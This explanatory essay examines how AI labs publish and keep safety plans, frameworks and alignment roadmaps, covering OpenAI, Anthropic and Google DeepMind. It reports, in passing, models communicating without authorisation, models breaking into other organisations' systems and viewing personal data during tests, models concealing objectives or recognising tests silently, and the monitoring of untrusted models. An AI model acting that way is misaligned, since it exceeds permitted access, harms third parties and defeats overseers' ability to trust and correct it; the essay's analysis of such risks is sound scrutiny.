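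- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI also had much more computing power.
- From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose across several lengths of task. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

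The 3.1 figure is easy to misread as a measure of output. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran and divided by eight, so a single agent running around the clock counts as three workdays a day, whether or not it produces anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output". Tunguz, an investor, was more sceptical and compared it to paying for a second and third shift. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such metrics, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

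Success rates come closer to measuring an intern's usefulness, but an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often when results are hard to judge, this exclusion makes them look better than they are. The intervention figure covers tasks of up to eight hours, well short of "a few days". The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions don't refute OpenAI's claim, but they show that the definition is undemanding.

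Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the result and graded it. The complaint is fair, and OpenAI could have avoided much of it by publishing a test in 2025 and asking somebody else to run it. But OpenAI also disclosed the interventions and the tiny share of agents' work that went into high-level planning. A firm seeking only praise would have left these out, so readers can trust them more than the headline claim.

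OpenAI still has time to define its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher more precisely. It currently describes the researcher as a system that can work "under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", a description that a generous grader could almost apply to the automated research intern.

### What each audience could learn from the dates

Rival labs learned that OpenAI was organising its research around automation and expected to need eighteen months to go from an automated research intern to an automated researcher. A competitor could take that as a reason to hurry or to start safety work sooner. Rival labs also had logs of how their own staff used agents, which were probably better evidence about the pace of automation than Altman's remarks on a livestream.

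The dates were quite informative for recruits, even though nothing bound OpenAI to meet them. People could decide whether to apply based on whether they wanted to automate AI research or thought it reckless, and OpenAI had little reason to mislead either group.

Investors had more reason for caution. The Information reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the dates on a livestream the same day the company announced its restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft. A company has a strong incentive to sound optimistic on such a day, and investors would have to wait more than two years to find out whether the 2028 date was realistic.

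Governments may have gained the most, because even a rough date helps a legislature decide how urgent a law is. In September OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to get safely to full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. It also called for a legal requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards this. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants governments to make the labs' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory. Asking for regulation is evidence that a lab is careful if the law is likely to pass and would hurt a careless lab more than a careful one. If the law has no chance of passing, a careless lab can make the same request without risk.

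OpenAI hopes to encourage "a norm of public disclosure", and officials have already used one lab's disclosures to question another. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, cited OpenAI's account of a security incident in which staff had noticed unauthorised communication by models in late May but had not escalated it. Casar asked whether anyone had seen anomalous activity in Anthropic's own test environments before 23 July. OpenAI's account was an incident report rather than a plan, but officials could use a lab's dated plan in the same way, by asking every other lab for its date.

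### Did other labs copy Anthropic?

In 2023 Anthropic hoped that publishing its scaling policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors felt pressure to match each other's safeguards. In February 2026 it judged that this part of the plan had worked. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and that some companies had added classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after.

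A published framework could influence rivals by giving them a structure to copy, which makes writing their own easier, and by making it embarrassing not to have one. But the main evidence that it did influence them is the timing and Anthropic's own account, and the company has an obvious interest in claiming that influence.

Governments also pushed for such policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. The British government then asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI announced in late October, days before the summit, that it was writing such a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. In its list of voluntary commitments,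 Anthropic notes "considerable overlap" between the various schemes' requirements.

The labs also had a common source for the idea of a responsible scaling policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea, and Anthropic credited METR with inspiring its policy. A rival could have taken the idea from METR regardless of what Anthropic did.

All this happened within about ten months, so we can't tell from the dates who influenced whom, but the content of the frameworks is a better clue. The British government's list of recommended practices, issued five weeks after Anthropic's policy, included "responsible capability scaling", which is very close to the policy's name. Anthropic has encouraged officials to treat its approach as a standard. Its response to a draft report by a California working group cited its scaling policy as an example of "industry best practices" that the report's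 recommendations already reflected.

Some of the pressure from governments may have reflected Anthropic's or METR's influence on officials. Anthropic probably had more effect than governments on what the frameworks look like, but governments did more to ensure that every large developer had one, even before any law required it.

Anthropic also hoped to send rivals and governments a stronger signal later. When a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade them to act. Anthropic concedes that this mostly failed, because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold. It added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. Because the safeguards cost money, adding them was some evidence that Anthropic was cautious, but weak evidence that the models were dangerous, which is what other companies and governments needed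 to know.

### What recruits relied on

A researcher who joins a lab because of its safety policy is relying on the policy to last. According to thezvi, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and at $380 billion when it dropped the promise. A valuation doesn't measure what a pause would cost, but a lab with far more customers has far more to lose by stopping. The careful lab in the example above could likewise become unwilling to keep its promise if the cost of doing so rose from $10 million to $50 million. A recruit who judged Anthropic correctly in 2023 could still have been wrong about what it would do in 2026.

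The State of AI describes a researcher, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later left. Coxon thought the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. If this one person's account is accurate, Anthropic's public commitments gave Coxon a fairly accurate picture of what colleagues wanted to do, but didn't show how much competition would limit them.

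### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. US law lets investors sue a company over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them, and the usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. An insincere safety promise in such a filing would therefore expose the company to much more legal liability than one on a website.

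Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes some of the company's safety arrangements and intentions. Its cover gives the company's legal purpose, which includes developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs at thezvi, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company intends to accept embedded evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does. About a month later, however, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models, so that condition is not a promise to keep going whatever happens.

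When Anthropic tells investors about safety, it mostly describes what could go wrong. Mills (2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in its IPO filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warns that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

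The State of AI argues that such candour means more in a prospectus, where a company is legally liable for the risks it describes, than in Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI, which for years carried little risk for the company and helped its brand. But the liability mostly punishes a company for hiding a danger, so listing one more danger protects the company more than it hurts it. The specific disclosures are more informative than the general warnings. For example, Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that in one case a model had viewed an individual's personal information.

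Reviewers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Mills is probably comparing it with other companies' filings, and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about risks to anyone other than investors. A prospectus is written for potential investors, so the public would need to get that information from another document, such as the company's risk reports.

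The filing also contains evidence that Anthropic's safety positions have harmed the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of them. Anthropic had already refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A lab that cared only about revenue would probably have given in, so the refusal is a costly signal. It is good evidence that Anthropic will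 keep some limits on how customers use its models, but weaker evidence that it will finish the safety work on its roadmap.

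## How plans make a lab acceptable to outsiders

A lab gives up far less by publishing a safety framework than Anthropic did by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The framework can still make the lab look responsible to people who have never read it. Sociologists explained this effect decades before any AI developer wrote a safety framework.

### Why firms adopt the documents

In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often take on formal structures because outsiders expect them of a proper organisation, whether or not the structures help with the work. Schools were one of their main examples. Parents and officials can't easily tell how much a school teaches, but they can check that its teachers hold certificates and its courses have recognised titles. A school that passes these checks gets pupils and funding, and officials seldom look closely at the lessons.

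An AI lab is at least as hard to judge. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a lab's model but can't test whether it is safe. Its purchasing staff have heard that responsible labs publish safety frameworks, so they ask for one. A rival lab that wants the contract writes a framework too, with much the same headings. Running the tests described in the framework would take staff and might delay a launch, and the hospital wouldn't know whether a lab had run them. One lab runs them anyway because its managers think they matter, while the other puts them off.

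The second lab's behaviour is *decoupling*, a gap between an organisation's formal documents and what its staff do. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations could benefit from such a gap, because the documents satisfy outsiders while staff work as they see fit. This works only as long as nobody looks closely, so a decoupled organisation has good reason to avoid inspection and ask for trust.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In the first, an organisation has a policy and doesn't follow it. In the second, staff follow the policy, but it does little for its intended goal. They thought the second form was becoming more common as demands for accountability made the first harder to get away with. A lab could run every test it promised and still learn little about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

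### Fantasy documents

Decoupling applies when an organisation could do what its document says. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke instead studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. He calls them *fantasy documents* because they make an uncontrollable event look manageable.

One of Clarke's cases is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, a company owned by several oil firms, ran the pipeline and the port where tankers loaded, and it needed state approval for its contingency plan. The 1987 version included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, which it called highly unlikely. Under the plan, crews would reach the ship within about five hours and recover much of the oil at sea.

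Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska's response barge was out of service with its equipment unloaded, and it took more than twelve hours to arrive. Crews had too few booms and skimmers. Within three days a storm had spread the oil too widely to contain, and crews recovered only a small fraction of it.

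The barge's delay was ordinary decoupling, since Alyeska could have kept the barge ready. The recovery figures made the plan a fantasy. Nobody had ever contained a spill of that size in open water, so even a prompt barge would have left most of the oil in the sea. The planners had started from small spills, which crews knew how to clean up, and written as though a huge one would only require more equipment.

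An AI developer would be writing a fantasy document if it presented controlling AI far more capable than its researchers as a routine extension of today's methods. Most safety frameworks avoid this by leaving the hardest parts blank. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, describes no safeguards for models that reach its "critical" level, though OpenAI says it will add them before any model gets there. A blank section is little help in an emergency, but readers can see that the problem is unsolved, which Alaskans couldn't tell from Alyeska's scenario.

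Some general statements in the frameworks are closer to Clarke's idea. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", although it had not yet defined the safeguards for its next level of danger.

### How companies score on their promises

Sixteen companies had signed voluntary commitments to the White House by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

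The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none got full marks on the three questions, so the average could be at most 21 per cent.)

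Some of the points were easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. All sixteen got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, although it wasn't clear that members shared information about risks there. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

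The White House had set up no way to monitor any of this, and a company got the benefit of signing as soon as the announcement was made.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they had promised to publish a specific document. Only four had done so by that September, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By late 2025, twelve signatories had published the document and six others still had not.

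*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment earned more than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best passage on each point from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that had decades to develop their practices.

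More telling is what the frameworks leave out. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and seven got zero for internal audit. That is what Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict, because an organisation can publish a policy without inviting anyone to compare it with practice. But G42, an Emirati company, promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures. (SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

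### Grades for existential safety

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence was gathered up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had given each of those three companies a D and failed the rest.

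Even these grades overstate the quality of the companies' planning, because the graded area also covers safety research, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies, and placed them above the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

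Companies got better grades for their safety frameworks, with a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. The difference fits the idea that labs work hardest on the document outsiders ask for. Frameworks may also be easier to write, since nobody yet knows what a good plan for controlling superhuman AI would contain.

The Future of Life Institute openly aims to put reputational pressure on companies, and its indicators partly reflect its own views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A lab could disagree with that policy and still have good safety practices. But this indicator falls under information sharing, so it doesn't explain the poor grades for existential safety.

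### What the scores show about practice

A high score for a published document shows that a company wrote the right things. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they could be underrating a company with strong practices and a thin framework, and overrating one with weak practices and a thorough framework. They gave the chipmaker NVIDIA 75 per cent for risk culture, the highest of the twelve companies, because its framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineers. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether NVIDIA's engineers take the drills seriously.

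A company's score for its documents can also differ a lot from its score for its wider behaviour. On these 65 criteria, Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The website AI Lab Watch, which also covers research and other conduct, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

The Future of Life Institute bases the grades in its index on news reports and tests of the companies' models as well as on documents. But it can't verify what companies say about their own practices and has to assume that their official reports are true, so a company that lied in its survey answers would probably get a better grade.

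Public documents are more useful for catching contradictions. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. This is what Bromley and Powell call policy without practice. A draft of the framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed that mismatch by changing the policy, dropping the thresholds from the final version published in August.

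An example from OpenAI is closer to the other form of decoupling. The company told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". The tests took place and may have protected customers, but they couldn't protect anyone from what the model did inside the company before testing was finished.

The index also happens to test whether plans make a lab acceptable to outsiders, because its reviewers are the sort of outsiders a lab would want to satisfy. One complained that Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, and it kept first place overall. Reviewers praised the framework's detail and its provisions for external review, which may well have deserved a higher grade, but a detailed document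 also seems to have made up for a weaker promise. Four companies with no framework at all still gained a little credit for signing commitments that one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

### When the law requires the document

Some places now require large developers to write these documents, whether or not they want outsiders' approval. California's SB 53 covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the dangers of using its models internally. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and much the same approach. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires a framework for models that could cause large-scale harm.

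| | Framework | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish it and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish it and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

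These rules mainly address the gap between policy and practice. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. California doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore follow a poor framework perfectly and still satisfy the regulator, which is Bromley and Powell's second form of decoupling. The EU Code goes further by requiring companies to define what risk they will accept and to justify their decisions to the AI Office.

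### One framework for the law and one for everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to these laws by writing a second framework and keeping their voluntary one. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go beyond what the law requires or differ from it.

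OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it needs for the EU. So OpenAI also has a fuller European document, and the AI Office can learn things from it that the public can't. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

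There are good reasons to keep a company's legal framework separate from its own safety plan. A legal document has to use the law's definitions, which may not suit researchers. OpenAI's legal framework, for instance, covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, while its Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A company may also be more willing to describe an ambitious practice if a failed experiment can't lead to a fine.

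A lab may put its least demanding promises in the document that a regulator can enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the company's legal framework a "watered-down" version of its earlier Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, but the legal framework has no such rule. The Preparedness Framework also applies to models used inside the company, which the legal framework covers only in some cases. On outside experts, the legal framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

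The criticism is partly right. The promise to stop development is the most demanding one OpenAI has made, and it appears only in the document that carries no fine. But the legal framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, and it covers manipulation of public opinion, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track. The older document's promises about outside testing were also fairly loose, since they applied only if OpenAI thought the tests necessary and good testers were available.

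The legal frameworks are mainly for regulators and the lawyers who deal with them. The voluntary ones have a wider audience of staff, recruits, customers, researchers and critics, most of whom can punish a lab only by leaving or complaining. If OpenAI ignored a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California probably couldn't fine it. Falsely claiming to have followed the rule is riskier, because SB 53 forbids a company to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

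The size of the fines matters as well. California's $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework. The EU's AI Office can fine a lab for supplying misleading information, and at 3 per cent of revenue, the fine for a lab with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. If money were all that mattered, such a lab would take far more care over what it told EU regulators than over what it told California's.

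### How symbolic promises can become real

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can accept much of this and still think an insincere promise is better than none. A company that publishes a policy for appearances may have to hire someone to run it, and that person will probably care about the job and learn where the company falls short. Outsiders can quote the policy back at the company, and managers who never meant to change much may find it easier to change than to explain why they haven't.

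The best evidence comes from research on equal opportunity at work, where companies also adopted many policies under legal and public pressure. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces over three decades, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that the most effective way to get more women and minorities into management was to make somebody responsible for it, such as a committee or full-time staff. Diversity training and manager evaluations were the least effective. If AI labs are similar, a framework that creates a post with real authority should do more than one that only lists principles. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether they put an executive in charge of risk, and eight got zero.

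OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the most encouraging example from an AI lab. Altman was a member when the company set it up in May 2024, so it was easy to dismiss as a gesture, but he left that September. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve OpenAI's restructuring, secured the committee's power to halt the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain, its chair, Zico Kolter, has since testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for a delay and met no pushback. At other times its requests for more data delayed models. Kolter gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the models were or how much the delays cost. The committee might also have had much less influence without the attorneys general.

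Critics have made good use of the documents too. The Not For Private Gain coalition could list what was missing from OpenAI's new legal framework only because it could compare it with the older one. It also pointed out in September 2026 that the Preparedness Framework still described the company as it was before the restructuring. A lab that had published nothing would have been much harder to criticise in such detail.

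The largest effect of the published plans may be the laws that followed. A dozen companies had published frameworks by the time California's legislators passed SB 53, so it was hard for the industry to argue that writing one was impractical. The state can now enforce commitments that were once voluntary. But companies that can be fined for breaking their frameworks have a reason to promise less, and California still lets them decide how much to promise.

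## How research plans help a lab find out what to do

California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but no law required them to publish alignment plans. These plans mostly describe research that hasn't worked yet, so a lab can't promise results the way it can promise to run a test, but it can still learn something by writing a plan.

Suppose a researcher believes that people could check a superhuman programmer's work if a second AI model pointed out the mistakes. This idea is hard to work on or argue with while it is only a hunch. When she writes it down, she has to ask separately whether the second model would find the mistakes and whether human judges would believe it. She may notice that nobody at the lab is studying whether the two models have the same blind spots. A critic who thinks shared blind spots would ruin the scheme can then challenge the plan on that point.

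The plan helps her explore if she changes it when she gets an answer and explains the change. Some companies in other fast-moving industries use planning methods designed entirely around testing assumptions like hers.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. It leaves unintentional mistakes by AI to ordinary safety engineering, and sets aside harms that arise from many people and systems interacting.

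The plan proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does what its developer intends, using *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. For example, two copies of a model might each try to show a human judge the flaws in the other's answer. The second is to treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, so that it can't do severe harm even if the training failed.

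The approach rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues discuss what would follow if the first or the last turned out to be false. The other entries in the right-hand column are inferences from their reasoning.

| Assumption | What Google DeepMind builds on it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using today's broad approach: learning and search, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms | Techniques that fit into existing training systems | If progress stalls, much of the research matters less, but so does the danger. If another approach takes over, many of the plans no longer apply |
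| AI won't stop improving at human level | AI helps people supervise AI | Some of the work on oversight proves unnecessary |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Protections that staff can put in place quickly | With decades to spare, slower theoretical research would have been a better investment |
| AI may speed up its own development | AI takes on part of the safety research | Researchers have more time than they expected |
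| General abilities don't jump far ahead of computing power, data and research effort | Testing as models improve, and preparing only for the next few steps up in scale | Dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards, and preparing for every possibility costs too much |

The three middle assumptions are cautious. If they are wrong, the company has prepared for a danger that is smaller or comes later than it expected. But a new approach to building AI, or a large jump in ability, could leave the company unprotected.

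The case for self-acceleration is the most mathematical. Shah and colleagues borrow a model from economics in which $A$ is the efficiency of AI software and $I$ is research effort:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers $c$, then $I = cA$, and the growth rate becomes $\theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. So growth speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent if $\lambda = 1.2$ and lowers it by 11 per cent if $\lambda = 0.83$.

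The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could easily be above 1. For several other kinds of software, the typical estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model overestimates growth by leaving out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, and underestimates it by leaving out the growing supply of computers. Google DeepMind concludes that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for, which seems right on this evidence.

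### The assumption that abilities don't jump

Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow smoothly relative to inputs such as research effort, but not necessarily over time. If AI systems begin to do most of the research, effort could multiply within months and abilities could rise sharply with it, and the assumption would still hold.

They can also tolerate some surprising jumps in ability, as long as the jumps are not too large, too frequent or too general. Going from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step would be too large. A jump in one narrow skill worries them less, because a complicated plan needs many skills and the model would probably get stuck on another.

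The evidence for smooth growth is better for overall ability than for single tasks. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Researchers in another study made predictions for models with ten times the computing power and were off by up to 20 points. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few leaps from around chance to above 90 per cent, such as GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip models up. Each leap came with roughly ten times the training computation or more.

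The way a model is scored can make its progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. As a model's success rate on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, its score rises from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. Researchers who track individual steps see steady progress. But Shah and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, and that researchers may think of the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

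The plans also describe a surprise that no lab would foresee from its own training runs. Someone outside the company might find a technique that makes an already released model far more capable. Every user could then have access to abilities that no safety team had tested.

The assumption is hard to disprove. Nobody has a good measure of research effort once AI does much of the work, so Google DeepMind could explain almost any jump by saying that effort had jumped too. People also need calendar time to fix a security system or decide whether to release a model, which the assumption doesn't guarantee. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will speed up safety work as well, so preparations can keep pace. They expect this in the near term because safety and capability researchers do many of the same tasks, but admit that the longer-term balance is hard to predict. If AI helps capability research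 much more than safety research, preparations can fall behind even when progress is smooth relative to inputs.

### Working backwards from success

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay on what a leading lab would have to get done. Anthropic allowed Bowman to publish it but isn't bound by it, and Bowman expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

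Bowman divides the future into three chapters and gives the lab no tasks in the last one. By then AI is broadly superhuman and acts faster than people can follow, so a lab that hasn't solved the main safety problems probably can't recover from its mistakes. The lab therefore needs methods for aligning superhuman AI before the middle chapter ends. In that chapter AI can replace a person in any remote job, and Bowman expects it to do most of the alignment research. The lab needs to be able to trust this AI with the research, so in the first chapter it has to align the AI fairly well, build safeguards in case the alignment fails, and protect the weights from theft.

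Working backwards shows a lab what it needs to start early. Good tests for dangerous abilities take many attempts, so Bowman wanted Anthropic to have the tests for each level of danger ready one level ahead, even if they seemed premature. Bowman also saw that other people would need to trust Anthropic's judgement that a model was safe, and that Anthropic couldn't set up its own independent judge. Bowman called the lack of respected outside organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address. Two years later, one of Anthropic's roadmap goals was a proposal on government support for outside evaluators.

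The division into chapters is a weaker part of the essay because it depends on danger rising predictably with ability. Bowman takes the list of goals more seriously than their order.

### What became of OpenAI's 2022 bets

OpenAI's three main bets were human feedback, AI-assisted evaluation and automated alignment research.

The bet on AI-assisted evaluation has lasted best. Google DeepMind's amplified oversight is a version of it, and Bowman, who called the same general idea *scalable oversight*, described it as the central pillar of alignment work. Developers still train models partly on human feedback, but people can't reliably judge work that is beyond their abilities, so Google DeepMind doesn't plan to rely on human overseers alone.

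Alignment research is only partly automated, because OpenAI's automated research intern still needs human direction. Shah and colleagues agree that labs should automate alignment research when they can, but they see automation as a way to speed up the work rather than its main aim.

Two of OpenAI's supporting assumptions were less accurate. The company expected fairly narrow systems to be enough for alignment research and easier to align than general ones. It also thought language models suited the job because, without further training, they weren't independent agents with goals of their own. The models labs now use for research are general-purpose agents, and some of Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

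OpenAI warned readers about some of the plan's weaknesses. It admitted that it was putting too little into interpretability, and that even the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it wasn't properly aligned.

### How Anthropic's interpretability plan changed

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts people could understand and explaining how the parts worked together. Bowman's essay shows why the company wanted this. Success would roughly mean being able to prove that a model had some property. Even partial success could provide some of the strongest evidence for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe.

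Single neurons were the obvious parts to study, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained other networks, called *sparse autoencoders*, to separate the concepts.

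The separated version left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that passing a language model's activity through one of the best autoencoders usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert worse prediction into an accurate figure for lost computing power. Even so, a loss anywhere near that size is serious for a safety case, because the missing part might include the dangerous behaviour.

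Translating a model's activity into text has worked better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The pair can do well only if the description carries useful information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings in other ways.

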